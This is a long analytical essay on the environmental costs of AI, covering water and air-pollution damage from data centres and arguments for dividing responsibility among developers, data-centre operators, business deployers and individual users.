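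Discussions of water use often confuse withdrawal with consumption. Withdrawal is all the water a site takes from a river, an aquifer or the city supply. Consumption is the part that does not go back, mostly because it evaporates. A power plant that passes river water through its cooling system once withdraws a huge amount but returns nearly all of it, warmer than before. A plant with cooling towers withdraws much less but evaporates most of it.

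A data centre's own cooling also uses water, and companies often report only that part. Google's figure of 0.26 millilitres for a median Gemini prompt, about five drops, leaves out the water used to generate the electricity. A data centre that cools itself without evaporating water usually needs more electricity, which may increase water use at a power plant elsewhere.

Suppose a river basin can supply 100 million litres a day without running down its reserves. If farms and towns consume 40 million, a data centre can consume another 5 million without leaving anyone short. If they already consume 98 million, the same 5 million exceeds the supply by 3 million, so either someone goes without or the reserves shrink. A 2021 study by Siddik, Shehabi and Marston, quoted by Mytton, found that a fifth of American data centres' direct water use comes from moderately to highly stressed river basins.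 Nearly half of the servers get at least some of their power from plants in water-stressed regions.

Google's data centres in The Dalles, a small city on the dry side of Oregon's Cascade mountains, used about 355 million gallons (1.3 billion litres) of water in 2021. That was more than a quarter of the city's total, according to records the city released after a legal dispute with a newspaper. Some of that water leaves as wastewater, so consumption is lower, and the volume alone does not show that anyone went short. Oregon ranks well in the table, but a company that moved work there to reduce harm from air pollution could increase the demand for water in a dry area.

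The source of the water also matters. Chow reports that xAI began work in Memphis on an $80 million plant to clean sewage for cooling, and that a steelworks and the regional power authority agreed to use some of the recycled water instead of drawing on the aquifer below the city. If the plant operates as planned, it could leave more drinking water in the ground than before. Faivre and Cen cite accounts from other towns with data centres where changes in water pressure interrupted residents' supply.

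### Moving the work to spread the burden

If companies can route requests almost anywhere, they could also use routing to reduce the harm. Ren proposes minimising the damage in the worst-affected region rather than the total damage. In his example, one data centre uses one litre of water per unit of work, another uses two, and there are 90 units to do. Sending everything to the first would use 90 litres, all from one community. Ren would send it two-thirds of the work, so that each community loses 60 litres. The worst-affected community then loses a third less water, but total use rises from 90 litres to 120.

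Whether that is an improvement depends on where the data centres are. The extra 30 litres may be well worth using if the efficient data centre is in a desert and the other is beside a full reservoir, but the split wastes that water if both have plenty. Ren acknowledges that a real system would also have to consider whether a region is already disadvantaged.

Han and colleagues tested a related idea in a simulation of one technology company's 13 American data-centre locations. The simulation started from the company's actual electricity use in 2023 and allowed each site to take up to one and a half times its usual load. Every five minutes, it sent work to the sites with the lowest combined electricity price, carbon cost and health cost. With carbon priced at $50 a tonne, the health cost fell by 25 per cent, from $393 million to $294 million a year. Electricity costs fell by 3 per cent and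 carbon emissions by 2 per cent.

Minimising carbon alone cut emissions by 7 per cent but raised the health cost by 3 per cent. The sites with lower-carbon power tended to have slightly higher health costs, partly because health damage depends on who lives downwind. A carbon price can therefore push work towards places where air pollution does more harm.

The savings depend on spare capacity. The health cost fell by 11 per cent when each site could take 20 per cent more than its usual load, and by 42 per cent when each could take double. Idle AI chips are expensive, so few companies would buy them just to make routing cleaner. The simulation minimised the total health cost, so it does not show whether the remaining damage would be spread more evenly.

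### Far from homes, but still on the grid

Memphis is not typical. Ostrovsky points out that many data centres are far from dense populations or use existing grids instead of their own turbines. Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues studied the locations of more than 5,000 existing and announced American data centres. Those due to open between 2026 and 2030 are in areas with an average of 383 people per square kilometre, compared with 1,534 for those that opened between 2010 and 2023. The researchers did not find that data centres are systematically in poorer areas or in areas with more non-white residents. This is evidence that the sites themselves do not fit the broader claim by Schön and colleagues that AI's environmental harm falls disproportionately on marginalised communities.

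In *Communities Close to EPA-Regulated Data Centers Face Heightened Air Pollution*, Hampton and Nost (2025) found that people living within a mile of data centres regulated by the federal environmental agency face air pollution above the national median, with communities of colour worse off than others. But these areas may have had dirty air before the data centres arrived, so the comparison does not show that the data centres caused it.

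An isolated site spares people the noise and generator exhaust. But if it runs on the grid, most of its air pollution still comes from power plants, and the people near those plants may live in another state. Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues say their estimates do not show which communities are harmed. In Muller's model, total damage is largest in big cities such as Houston and Dallas, because even slightly worse air affects millions of people.

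Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues also conclude that steering data centres to better locations would do little to reduce total pollution. They calculated that about 97 per cent of the growth in damage expected between 2024 and 2030 comes from building more capacity, and only about 3 per cent from changes in where companies build. The 3 per cent figure means that the planned sites are, on average, about as dirty as the existing ones, but it doesn't measure how much damage companies would avoid by choosing the cleanest sites. That amount could be large, because the researchers' regional figures for local air damage differ by a factor of 4.5.

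### What a single national charge would miss

Muller's figures for combined climate and local air damage average 9.8 cents per kWh. A national charge at that rate would be 3.2 cents too high for a data centre in Oregon, where the damage is 6.6 cents, and 5.4 cents too low in Iowa, where it is 15.2 cents. Because the charge would be the same in both states, it would give a company no reason to prefer Oregon. It also wouldn't reward a data centre in Iowa for buying cleaner power.

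The simple remedy for the climate damage is to charge for each tonne of carbon dioxide instead of each kilowatt-hour, and one national price per tonne can be right everywhere. The price for nitrogen oxides has to vary by location, because a tonne does more harm upwind of a city than in an empty desert. The amount of water used per kilowatt-hour also varies. Turbines that a company runs on its own site need separate treatment too, because their emissions may differ greatly from the regional grid's.

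Charges for local air damage would therefore have to vary by region or, better, by power plant. Current estimates are good enough to justify a higher rate in Iowa than in Oregon, but a rate set for Tennessee today could be wrong by a factor of three.

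## Why hold developers and data-centre operators responsible?

Most academics who have written about AI's environmental impact hold developers responsible for reducing it. *The ethics in sustainable AI* (Kudina, van Uffelen and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 92 publications from a database search in March 2024 and recorded whom each one held responsible. Developers came up 73 times, engineering researchers 22 times, policymakers 17 times and users only six times.

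These numbers reflect the field's assumptions more than its arguments. Most of the research came from computer science, engineering and the natural sciences, and few of the publications explicitly cited an ethical principle. Thirty-eight covered training alone, for which the developer is the obvious party to hold responsible, and only two covered use alone. The tally has no category for data-centre operators.

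*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern among 272 AI experts, who rated responsibility for 24 kinds of AI risk over three anonymous rounds. For nearly every risk, the median expert gave developers of general-purpose models 4 or 5 out of 5. Members of the public affected by AI mostly got 2 or 3, and companies that supply computing power also scored comparatively low. But environmental harm is only one of the 24 risks. Most of the others involve harms such as fraud and cyberattacks, where it makes no difference how a data centre gets its power.

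Neither result explains why the companies should be held responsible for the damage. Six arguments for doing so follow, and some apply more to one kind of company than to another.

### The decisions that change the damage most

People are generally held responsible for harm to the extent that they could have prevented it, and companies make most of the decisions that determine how much environmental harm an AI response does. The AI researcher Boris Ruf made this argument in a 2025 Project Syndicate article, *Why Frugal AI Alone Won’t Fix AI’s Energy Problem*. He argues that AI's carbon footprint depends mainly on the model's design, the data centre's efficiency and the emissions from its electricity, all of which suppliers control. He therefore thinks it is not enough for technology companies to promote "frugal AI", encouraging customers to pick the most energy-efficient model for each job.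 He expects users to have even less influence as models become part of larger applications, where people cannot tell which of their actions trigger a heavy computation.

Ruf gives no figures for this comparison, but published estimates allow a rough calculation. Suppose customers ask 1,000 questions of an assistant that reasons at length before every answer. At Bahi's 4.7 Wh per answer and 7.6 cents of climate damage per kWh, answering them causes about 36 cents of damage. The table shows how much one change would alter that amount.

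| Change | Who decides | Climate damage from 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 36 cents |
| Customers ask a quarter fewer questions | Customers | 27 cents |
| Short answers become the default | Developer | 2.6 cents |
| The data centre uses electricity as clean as Sweden's | Data-centre operator | 3.1 cents |
| The data centre uses electricity as dirty as Poland's | Data-centre operator | 53 cents |

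Data centres differ widely in how much carbon-free energy they use, even within one company. Schön and colleagues report that in 2020 only 4 per cent of the energy used by Google's data centre in Singapore was carbon-free, compared with 94 per cent in Finland. The design of the model and the hardware also affects energy use. Google cut the energy used by its median prompt 33-fold without any effort from customers.

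The companies' options are less effective than they look in the table. Given Bahi's range for a reasoning answer, switching to short answers could cut the damage by a factor of anywhere from 3 to 100, and some questions need the reasoning. Moving to a clean grid helps less if the data centre takes clean power that somebody else would have used. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) therefore suggests requiring operators to show that the environmental benefits they claim are additional, not just contractual.

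There is good reason to give customers some duties too. A critic of Ruf could argue that they have the most powerful option, because not asking a question avoids all of its damage. Where an app lets people turn off long reasoning, they can also make the same saving as the developer. But the company still has its own duties, because a default setting affects everyone, including the many people who never open the settings menu, while one customer's restraint affects only that customer's questions.

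Companies also face limits on where they can build data centres. *What's Your Stake in Sustainability of AI?*, by Kim, Rothschild and colleagues, lists the usual reasons for choosing a site: safety from natural and human-made hazards, supplies of power and water, and closeness to customers. Moving data centres to countries with clean power can also conflict with governments' efforts to keep data within their borders. But Kim and colleagues add that environmental sustainability has not historically been the main consideration. Companies had some freedom to give it more weight, and they are responsible for how they used that freedom.

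### The history of the personal carbon footprint

Appeals to individual users attract suspicion partly because the oil company BP once made similar appeals. In the 1990s William Rees and Mathis Wackernagel developed the ecological footprint, a measure of how much land and water a population needs to support its way of life. In the mid-2000s BP popularised the personal carbon footprint through an online calculator and advertising campaign that invited people to work out their own emissions. Critics have since accused BP of shifting attention from the fuel it sold to the habits of the people who bought it.

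The carbon calculator was useful even though an oil company promoted it for its own benefit. Most of the carbon in a barrel of oil enters the air when customers burn it, and the calculator helped them see how much they were responsible for. The case for holding users responsible is weaker for AI. A motorist chooses the car, owns it and decides how far to drive it, whereas a chatbot user doesn't own the machines that do the work and has no say in where they are or what powers them.

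HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, has discussed showing people the resources their AI use consumes, in the hope that embarrassment will lead them to use it less, as "flight shame" leads some people to fly less. It warns that treating the problem as an individual one risks shifting the burden to users, and that people who rely on AI at work may have little choice about using it.

### Only the companies can measure it

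Google could measure the energy a median prompt uses (Elsworth et al.) because it runs the machines, while outsiders have to estimate it. When a company can find out how much harm it does, and its customers and neighbours can't, it is reasonable to make the company measure that harm and answer for it. Otherwise it could avoid responsibility by not measuring.

Even specialists go wrong without such measurements. Kudina and colleagues repeat an estimate that writing a 100-word email with AI takes 0.14 kWh, more than 400 times Bahi's value for a short answer. Kim and colleagues cite an estimate of 500 millilitres of water for every 10 to 50 responses, or 10 to 50 millilitres each, while Google reports 0.26 millilitres for a median prompt. The first water estimate is higher partly because it is for an older model and includes water used at power plants, but an ordinary customer who saw both numbers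 couldn't know that.

This argument supports a duty to disclose more clearly than a duty to pay. Once a company publishes good figures, its customers know them too, but the figures are only averages, which soon go out of date and hide differences between data centres. If the price included the harm, customers wouldn't need to measure anything.

### Whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should generally place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. The aim is to minimise the combined cost of accidents and precautions, regardless of who was morally at fault. The law's choice would matter less if the parties could bargain with each other as Coase described, but millions of chatbot users cannot negotiate with everyone who lives downwind of a power plant.

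If a programmer's time is worth $15 an hour, spending one minute working out whether a lighter model could handle a task costs 25 cents, which is more than the climate damage from 20 agent tasks. If a developer's model gives a billion short answers a day, those answers do about $9.4 million of climate damage a year. Spending $100,000 on engineering that cuts the energy used by each answer by a tenth would prevent $940,000 of that damage every year, and would take one decision by the developer instead of millions by users.

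Companies already have a financial reason to use less electricity, because they pay for it. But if cleaner power costs more, an operator has a financial reason to buy it only if it has to pay for the environmental damage that dirtier power causes.

A harder problem is that the party able to prevent a harm most cheaply varies with the harm. The owner of a power plant is usually best placed to filter its exhaust, the data-centre operator to save cooling water, and the developer to make the model efficient. A business that leaves an agent running all night on a pointless job can prevent that waste more cheaply than anyone else. In a 1972 article, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff asked who is in the best position to compare the harm with the cost of avoiding it and to act on the answer. For most decisions about how a model runs, that is the developer or the operator, because they have the measurements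 and the controls.

### Who counts as the polluter?

In 1972, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, adopted the polluter-pays principle, which holds that polluters should pay for the measures governments require to keep the environment in an acceptable state. Its original purpose was largely to prevent the trade distortions that would arise if some governments paid for their industries' pollution controls and others did not. Governments and courts have since extended the principle in some cases to the damage that remains after those measures.

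The polluter is easy to identify in the case of xAI's gas turbines in Southaven, because the business that needs the computing also burns the gas. Most data centres use the grid, where one company burns the fuel and several other parties create the demand for electricity. A developer can argue that it only supplies what people demand, and a customer can argue that the developer decided how to supply it.

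The OECD's text does not settle this dispute. It expects the price of goods to reflect the cost of controlling pollution from their production or use, so customers may end up bearing part of that cost. A 1975 recommendation by the Council of the European Communities is more useful. It defines a polluter as someone who directly or indirectly damages the environment, or who creates the conditions for such damage. Where several parties in a chain contribute, it suggests charging at the point where there are the fewest businesses and control is easiest, or where the charge would do most to improve the environment.

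By that test, charging developers and operators makes more sense than charging millions of customers. But the same reasoning often favours charging the power plant, which measures its fuel and already deals with environmental regulators. Where a government does not charge the plant for all the damage it causes, charging the operator is a practical alternative. It also makes sense to charge the operator for its own cooling water, backup generators and demands on the grid, because a charge on power plants would not cover them.

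### Should those who profit pay?

Another argument is that whoever gains from an activity should bear its costs. According to a guide from the University of Ottawa, the public shares the environmental burden of large language models while the benefits increasingly go to private companies. The money and the damage also tend to go to different places, as Muller's figures for Virginia and California suggested.

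But customers gain too, and those who use a free chatbot may gain a lot without paying anything. Profit is also a poor guide to how much a company should owe, because a charge based on profit would take more from a profitable company running on clean power than from a loss-making one running on coal, and would give neither a reason to pollute less.

The argument works better when one party benefits at another's expense. If a data centre uses the last spare capacity on a local power line, the next factory must wait or help to pay for a new line. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* takes this narrower view, arguing that operators that benefit from scarce grid or water capacity can reasonably be required to disclose what they use, contribute to infrastructure costs and adjust their demand when supplies are tight. An operator's obligations then depend on the capacity it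 takes rather than on its profits.

### Features that nobody asked for

Some AI use is not the user's decision. Beignon, Thibault and Maudet (2025), in *Imposing AI*, collected 90 examples of AI features added to 53 existing applications and websites. Strava, a sports-tracking app, added AI comments on people's workouts without a way to turn them off. Snapchat kept its assistant at the top of the conversation list, and users could not remove it. In Notion, a note-taking app, users could start the assistant by accident when they pressed the space bar. Some apps let people refuse a feature only temporarily, with buttons such as "maybe later".

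Beignon and colleagues gathered their examples from their own use, from friends and colleagues, and from appeals on social media, and they say the examples are not representative. They also did not measure how much extra use the designs caused. A large, colourful button doesn't run the model until someone presses it. The argument is strongest for features that run by themselves, such as an AI summary above search results, because the model runs before the user can decide whether to read the summary.

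If a billion people each received one unwanted short automatic answer a day, the climate damage would again be about $9.4 million a year, less than a thousandth of the total for AI servers. Heavier automatic features, such as the AI dubbing that YouTube began adding to videos, could do more damage.

When an app generates AI answers automatically, the company that set that default is responsible for them. This may be the developer, as when Google adds its own model to its own products, or a deployer such as Strava. Many people are glad to have these features, and those who dislike them can often use a different app, but that does not mean they requested the answers.

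### How everyone can blame someone else

With so many companies involved, each can claim that the most serious environmental impacts lie outside its responsibility. Schön and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Falk and others, call this an accountability gap. A developer can blame the data centre's power supply, the operator can blame its customers' demand for computing, and the power company can say that it is obliged to serve them all.

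Users can also shift responsibility to others. *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) applies Pierre Peyretou's idea of an "inaction triangle" to AI. Citizens blame large technology companies for lacking climate ambition, the companies reply that they are only meeting the needs of customers and other stakeholders, and each has a reason to wait for someone else to act.

Kudina and colleagues call AI's environmental impact a "problem of many hands" because so many parties are involved. They criticise the common assumption that one identifiable owner can fix it, usually with better technology. They are right that no developer can clean up a power grid alone. But the problem will persist if nobody has a specific duty to address it. The practical answer is to give each company, before any harm occurs, a duty that matches the decisions it makes.

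### Dividing the duties between two companies

A company that runs its own models in its own data centres, as Google does, is responsible for everything from the design of the model to the choice of site. When a developer rents computing from another company, the developer largely determines how many kilowatt-hours a task needs, and the operator largely determines how much environmental damage each kilowatt-hour does. If the developer supplies its own servers, it is also responsible for the choice of chips.

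The damage from a task is the energy it uses, which the developer can reduce, multiplied by the damage per kWh, which the operator can reduce. There is therefore no correct way to divide responsibility for causing it into, say, 60 per cent for the developer and 40 per cent for the operator. Suppose a task uses 10 kWh and each kWh does 10 cents of damage, for a total of $1. If either the developer halves the energy or the operator halves the damage per kWh, the total falls to 50 cents. If both act, it falls to 25 cents.

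A contract can give both the developer and the operator a reason to reduce harm without dividing the blame between them. For example, the operator could pay a charge for the actual damage and bill the developer a fixed 10 cents per kWh. The developer would then save 10 cents for every kWh it avoided using, and if the operator reduced the damage to 5 cents per kWh, it would keep the other 5. The fixed rate would need updating as the grid became cleaner, and how much of the charge the operator could pass on to the developer would depend on their bargaining power.

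The developer also needs to know how much electricity its work uses. *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that cloud providers report the energy and carbon for each customer's workload, voluntarily at first and later by law, and asks developers to publish the energy and emissions of training. It also lists attributing emissions across several cloud companies as an unsolved problem, which matters because one service may run in many data centres with different owners. *The Fallacy of Sustainable Generative AI* (2026) looks for ways to help operators demonstrate the gains from reducing their energy use. European Union rules already require reporting on each facility, but a facility's total does not show how much of the electricity a developer's own model used.

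Open-weight models need a different division of responsibility. The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and when a developer publishes them, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model. *Position* (Raza, Zarubiieva and colleagues, 2026) contrasts open models with closed ones such as GPT-4, whose use the provider can measure in its own data centres. Use of an open model is spread over many independent hosts, and nobody has a complete record of it.

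The developer of an open model cannot measure its use by other people or choose the power supply, and it may earn nothing from that use. The arguments from control, knowledge and benefit therefore apply mainly to whoever runs the model. A cloud company that hosts the model should have the same duties as any other data-centre operator, plus the duties over default settings that a developer would have for a closed model. If someone runs it on a home computer, a carbon charge on the power plant would reach them through their electricity bill. Companies also could not escape the cost of their own use by publishing the weights, because they would still pay for the electricity they used to run the model.

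The developer is still responsible for the model's design. Raza and colleagues propose publishing energy figures for a standard query on named hardware, so that hosts can estimate how much energy the model would use on their own machines. They also want voluntary records of the adapted versions other people make, because these could together use more computing than the original training. For Llama 3, an open model from Meta, they estimate the total at half to three times the computing Meta used to train it.

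Their inputs do not support that estimate. They cite 146 documented adaptations, each taking at most 500 hours on one chip. That is no more than 73,000 chip-hours, less than 1 per cent of the 7.7 million that Meta used. Adaptations would reach half of Meta's total only if there were thousands of large ones that nobody has documented. Recording adaptations has some value, but the records would not cover the electricity that hosts use to run these models for customers, which only the hosts can measure.

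## What do individual and business customers owe?

Developers and operators can reduce the harm from each answer, but their customers decide how many answers to request. Computer Weekly's *The digital diet and the growing cost of AI energy use* (2026) accepts that Microsoft, Google and Amazon should pay the full cost that their data centres impose on society. But it warns that exempting customers creates a moral hazard, where people are careless because they know someone else will cover their losses. If the companies absorb the whole burden, it argues, users have no reason to change their behaviour, and a service that feels free encourages frivolous use.

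Whether that happens depends on prices. If a charge on the operator's pollution raises token prices, a business that buys tokens has a reason to waste fewer of them. Someone on a free plan or a fixed monthly subscription has no such reason, because an extra request still costs them nothing. The moral hazard is therefore real for free and flat-rate use, and wherever a company absorbs the charge instead of raising its prices.

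According to Computer Weekly, customers also have duties: businesses should choose small, specialised models, and individuals should remember that every request uses physical resources. The case for such duties is much stronger for businesses than for individuals.

### Why a business has more to answer for

Computer Weekly's *AI infrastructure, shared responsibility and the real cost of progress* describes companies' AI workloads as "strategic choices" that boards and technology chiefs make to gain efficiency and competitive advantage, and argues that a company that benefits from those choices cannot credibly deny all responsibility for their effects on other people. Such a company should ask whether a system needs to run around the clock, whether the model is larger than the job requires, and whether environmental figures influence the design or only appear in a report afterwards.

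This argument is stronger when it appeals to the deployer's choice than to its gain, since profit is as poor a guide to what a deployer owes as to what a developer owes. The online shop, for example, uses an assistant to answer questions about late parcels. If the shop picks a model that reasons at length before every reply, the answers do about 14 times as much climate damage as short ones would. The shop's customers cannot make that choice and probably do not know it exists. The developer cannot make it well, because only the shop knows that most of the questions are about parcels.

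A deployer pays for the tokens it uses, so it already has a commercial reason to avoid waste. Its duty is to limit the harm to other people that saving money does not prevent. Its token bill does not show where the electricity came from, and a cheap model running on coal power may do more harm than an expensive one running on hydropower. Employees who use the company's account don't see the bill.

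### Is one person's chat too small to matter?

The data scientist Hannah Ritchie argues in *What's the carbon footprint of using ChatGPT?* that giving up five chatbot questions a day achieves nothing for the climate and may do net harm, because people lose the benefit of the answers. At the old estimate of 3 Wh per question, asking ten questions a day for a year would emit 11 kg of carbon dioxide, or 0.16 per cent of the average British person's annual 7 tonnes. She thinks the true energy figure is closer to 0.3 Wh, which would make the share about a tenth as large. She makes an exception for people who generate a lot of video or audio, and she does not deny that AI's total demand for electricity is a problem.

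The Bennett School (2025), a public policy school at the University of Cambridge, draws the same conclusion for governments. It sees little sense in discouraging people from using chatbots when they could insulate their homes instead, and suggests requiring AI companies to report their electricity and water use.

Masley argues in *A short summary of my argument that using ChatGPT isn't bad* that small individual emissions add up in absolute terms but do not become a larger share of the total. If chatbots cause one part in 100,000 of each person's emissions, they cause about one part in 100,000 of everybody's, so people who want to cut emissions should start with something bigger. He adds that chatting takes up time that people might otherwise spend driving or shopping. Reading a thousand 100-word answers would take about six and a half hours and raise an average American's emissions for the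 day by about 1 per cent.

Masley's point about shares is a good guide to priorities, but it does not show that a small harm needs no justification. Even a tiny harm would be worth avoiding if that required no sacrifice. For chat, though, the harm is smaller than the burden of spending even a second thinking about it.

### Can a negligible contribution be wrong?

Philosophers have long disputed a similar case, driving for pleasure. Sinnott-Armstrong (2005), in *It's Not My Fault*, imagines taking a fuel-hungry car out on a Sunday just for fun. He surveys the moral principles that might forbid this and finds none that he can defend. He argues that a principle against causing harm does not rule out the drive, because climate change would be just as bad if he stayed at home. He thinks individuals should put their effort into collective action instead. Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong (2018), in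 *What's Wrong with Joyguzzling?*, defend the same conclusion for any reasonable amount of emissions, even when enjoyment is the only purpose.

According to university lecture notes headed *Walter Sinnott-Armstrong (=SA)*, Sinnott-Armstrong accepts that it is morally better not to waste fuel and that people who refrain deserve praise. He denies only that they are obliged to refrain.

The philosopher John Broome argues that one person's emissions may do harm and certainly do *expected* harm, according to the summaries of his papers in *Writings on Climate Change to 4 November 2024* (Broome, 2024). Expected harm is the sum of the harm of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability. An action with a one-in-a-million chance of doing $1 million of damage, and otherwise none, has an expected harm of $1.

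*Against Broome's "Against Denialism"* (Bakshi, 2023) sets out the steps of the argument. The atmosphere is chaotic, so a tiny disturbance today leads to entirely different weather in a few decades. A Sunday drive will therefore change where typhoons form and who catches cholera. This will change who lives and who dies, though nobody can know which people will be affected. The drive is about as likely to do good as harm, but the extra carbon dioxide makes the average outcome slightly worse. Broome uses the social cost of carbon to measure that difference.

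Bakshi objects that breathing out also disturbs the atmosphere, so the same argument implies that people ought to skip a breath whenever they can. Staying at home disturbs it too, so by Broome's reasoning, driving and not driving both seem wrong. Broome has a better answer than Bakshi allows. All these acts change the weather, but the changes are as likely to help as to hurt. The expected harm comes from adding carbon to the air, and breathing only returns carbon that plants recently took out of it. Bakshi also doubts whether expected value is the right guide when probabilities are tiny. That doubt is harder to dismiss, and philosophers have not settled it.

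If Broome is right, a chatbot question does about 0.003 cents of expected harm. Someone who only weighs harms against benefits should still ask any question worth more than that. Broome himself is stricter, because he regards rich people's emissions as an injustice to those they harm, which a benefit to the emitter does not excuse. He recommends offsetting them by paying to remove or prevent an equal amount. Someone who sends 20 messages a day would need to offset less than 2 kg of carbon dioxide a year.

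*Climate Harms* casts doubt on the argument from each person's expected harm and instead bases a duty to offset on the harm that emitters cause together. This avoids having to trace damage to one car trip or one prompt, but it leaves open how much each member of such a large group owes.

### What agents change

The reassuring figures are for people who type questions into a chat box. Zeke Hausfather reports in The Climate Brink that his AI agents used an average of 3 kWh a day, more than two refrigerators use. Over a year, their emissions would equal about 2 per cent of an average American's, or half those of a return flight between San Francisco and New York. His use is unusually heavy, but not extreme. Ritchie estimates that a hypothetical heavy user who makes 24 agent requests a day would use 2.4 kWh daily.

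Masley relies on a link between energy use and the user's attention, but agents can also use energy while unattended. Nearly 9,000 short answers use 3 kWh, and one person would need 57 hours to read them at Masley's reading speed. An agent can use that much energy in a day while its user does something else, such as driving.

At this scale, it is no longer plausible that the harm is zero. Broome tentatively estimates that an average American's emissions shorten other people's lives by a total of six or seven years if the world responds very weakly to climate change, and by about half a year if it responds moderately strongly. If agents caused 2 per cent of those emissions, they would shorten other people's lives by a total of about seven weeks in the first case and four days in the second.

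That still does not make heavy use wrong. Paid work with agents is usually worth far more than the environmental damage it causes, and Hausfather doesn't tell users to feel guilty or abstain. He does distinguish between using five agents on a hard research problem and using them to settle a bet in a bar. He also says that restraint by today's few heavy users will not noticeably change total emissions. That is true for now, but it will be a weaker excuse as heavy use spreads.

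### Dividing one footprint among four parties

Sharing responsibility does not settle how much each party should report. Suppose the electricity for a batch of AI work causes 100 kg of carbon dioxide emissions. If the data-centre operator, the developer, the deployer and the user each count everything that went into their part, they report 400 kg between them. *Sharing responsibility along the supply chain to eliminate double and multiple-counting* (Centre for Integrated Sustainability Analysis, 2024) warns that when several companies count the same emissions, they can also claim, and perhaps sell, the same reduction several times.

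Gallego and Lenzen (2005), in *A consistent input-output formulation of shared producer and consumer responsibility*, devised a method for dividing the total into shares that do not overlap and leave nothing out. Each party keeps part of the emissions that reach it and passes the rest to its customers. In the simplest version, it keeps half. The operator keeps 50 kg and passes on 50, the developer keeps 25 and passes on 25, and the deployer keeps 12.5. The user is last in line and takes the remaining 12.5. (A full account would start with the power plant, which would keep a share of its own.)

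A fixed split has a flaw that *Shared producer and consumer responsibility* (Lenzen, Murray and colleagues, 2007) calls the agent problem, where an agent is a middleman. If a reseller buys the developer's tokens and sells them on unchanged, it takes 12.5 kg, and the deployer's and user's shares fall by half, even though nothing physical has changed. Companies can therefore shrink their reported footprints by splitting themselves up.

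Lenzen and colleagues solve this by tying each company's share to its value added, which is the price of what it sells minus the cost of what it buys from others. Suppose the operator spends $20 on electricity and other inputs and sells the computing for $40. It has added half of the value, so it keeps half of the emissions and passes the rest on. The developer turns that $40 of computing into $100 of tokens, so it keeps 60 per cent of the emissions passed to it. The deployer uses the tokens to provide a service worth $125 and keeps 20 per cent of what the developer passes on. The reseller adds no value, so it keeps no emissions and doesn't change the other companies' shares.

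| Party | Each counts everything | Half kept at each step | Half kept, with a reseller | By value added, with a reseller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre operator | 100 kg | 50 kg | 50 kg | 50 kg |
| Developer | 100 kg | 25 kg | 25 kg | 30 kg |
| Reseller | | | 12.5 kg | 0 kg |
| Deployer | 100 kg | 12.5 kg | 6.25 kg | 4 kg |
| User | 100 kg | 12.5 kg | 6.25 kg | 16 kg |
| Total | 400 kg | 100 kg | 100 kg | 100 kg |

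Lenzen and colleagues justify the rule by arguing that a company that adds a lot of value usually has a lot of control over its product. Temurshoev and Miller, in *Distance-based shared responsibility*, would instead base the shares on how far an industry is from the start of the supply chain.

Value added is a doubtful measure of control in AI. If the developer doubled its prices because its model became fashionable, its share would rise even though its influence over the power supply had not changed. The method also allocates shares based on money, so a person using a free chatbot would get none, however many videos they generated.

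These shares are useful for company reports, where the figures have to add up, but they would be a poor basis for charges. A user who paid for only 16 of the 100 kg would ignore most of the harm when deciding whether to make another request. If the operator paid for all 100 kg and every company passed the cost on in full, everyone in the chain would have to consider the whole harm, and the government would collect the money only once.

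### What customers can change, and what they do change

Choosing a smaller model is the most promising step. *Small is Sufficient* (2025) estimates that using a smaller but adequate model for each task could reduce AI's energy use by 27.8 per cent, or 31.9 TWh in 2025. At 7.6 cents of climate damage per kWh, that would avoid about $2.4 billion of damage a year. The possible saving ranges from 1 to 98 per cent depending on the task, so testing small models on each job would be much more useful than a general instruction to use them. Hausfather estimates that small models use a fifth to a seventh as much energy per token as the largest ones, although that estimate is based on prices.

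In an experiment with 365 participants, Klesel and Messer (2026), in *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, found that disclosing energy use raised the odds of choosing a small model more than 12-fold. If one person in ten would have chosen the small model anyway, that increase would bring the share to nearly six in ten. Participants who chose it did not prompt it differently, so heavier use did not cancel out the energy saving. But they were less satisfied and rated its quality lower, which Klesel and Messer attribute to a placebo effect. Outside an experiment, dissatisfied users may switch back to a larger model.

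In a test closer to everyday use, Patkar, Rani and colleagues (2026, *From Perception to Action*) gave 11 people a chatbot with three energy settings and a running estimate of consumption, and logged 278 prompts over five days. Participants chose the most efficient setting for 56 per cent of the prompts, but did not write shorter ones. Total energy use was an estimated 47 per cent lower than if they had used the most powerful setting every time, though they might not have done so. Together they saved about 145 Wh, roughly what one agent task uses. The researchers recruited participants from their own networks and sent them daily reminders. In a separate survey of 77 people, only 39 per cent said they would accept worse performance to save energy.

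Shortening an agent's sessions should save much more than shortening a prompt, because the agent rereads the whole history at every step. If each step adds the same amount of text, a session of 100 steps involves about twice as much rereading as two sessions of 50. Starting a new session saves nothing if the agent has to rebuild the lost context, but it makes sense when the next job is unrelated.

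For organisations, the most developed guidance comes from France. In 2024 the standards body AFNOR published a specification for "frugal AI", AFNOR SPEC 2314, which it wrote with Ecolab, an innovation unit in the French environment ministry. More than a hundred people from business, research, government and campaign groups contributed, according to Ecolab's *Digital ecological footprint*. The summary in Ecolab's *Référentiel général pour l’IA frugale* (2024) gives three conditions that a service must meet before anyone calls it frugal:

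- Somebody has shown that the job needs AI and that a less resource-hungry solution would not do.
- The producer, the supplier and the client have all adopted good practices to reduce the impact.
- The organisation has questioned its needs and uses beforehand, and aims to keep them within planetary limits.

The most valuable part of the specification is the requirement to justify using AI at all, because suppliers have little reason to raise the question. The condition about planetary limits is much harder to apply, since nobody can say what share of those limits to assign to one company's chatbot. Under the specification, organisations should also consider rebound effects, where people use a service more because it has become more efficient.

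Ecolab followed it in 2025 with a *Kit d'engagement pour une intelligence artificielle frugale au sein d'une organisation*, a list of 15 practices that organisations can copy into their own AI policies. The Sustainable AI Coalition's *Engagement Kit for Frugal AI* is an English version. The commitments are voluntary, and a company can adopt the wording without changing much.

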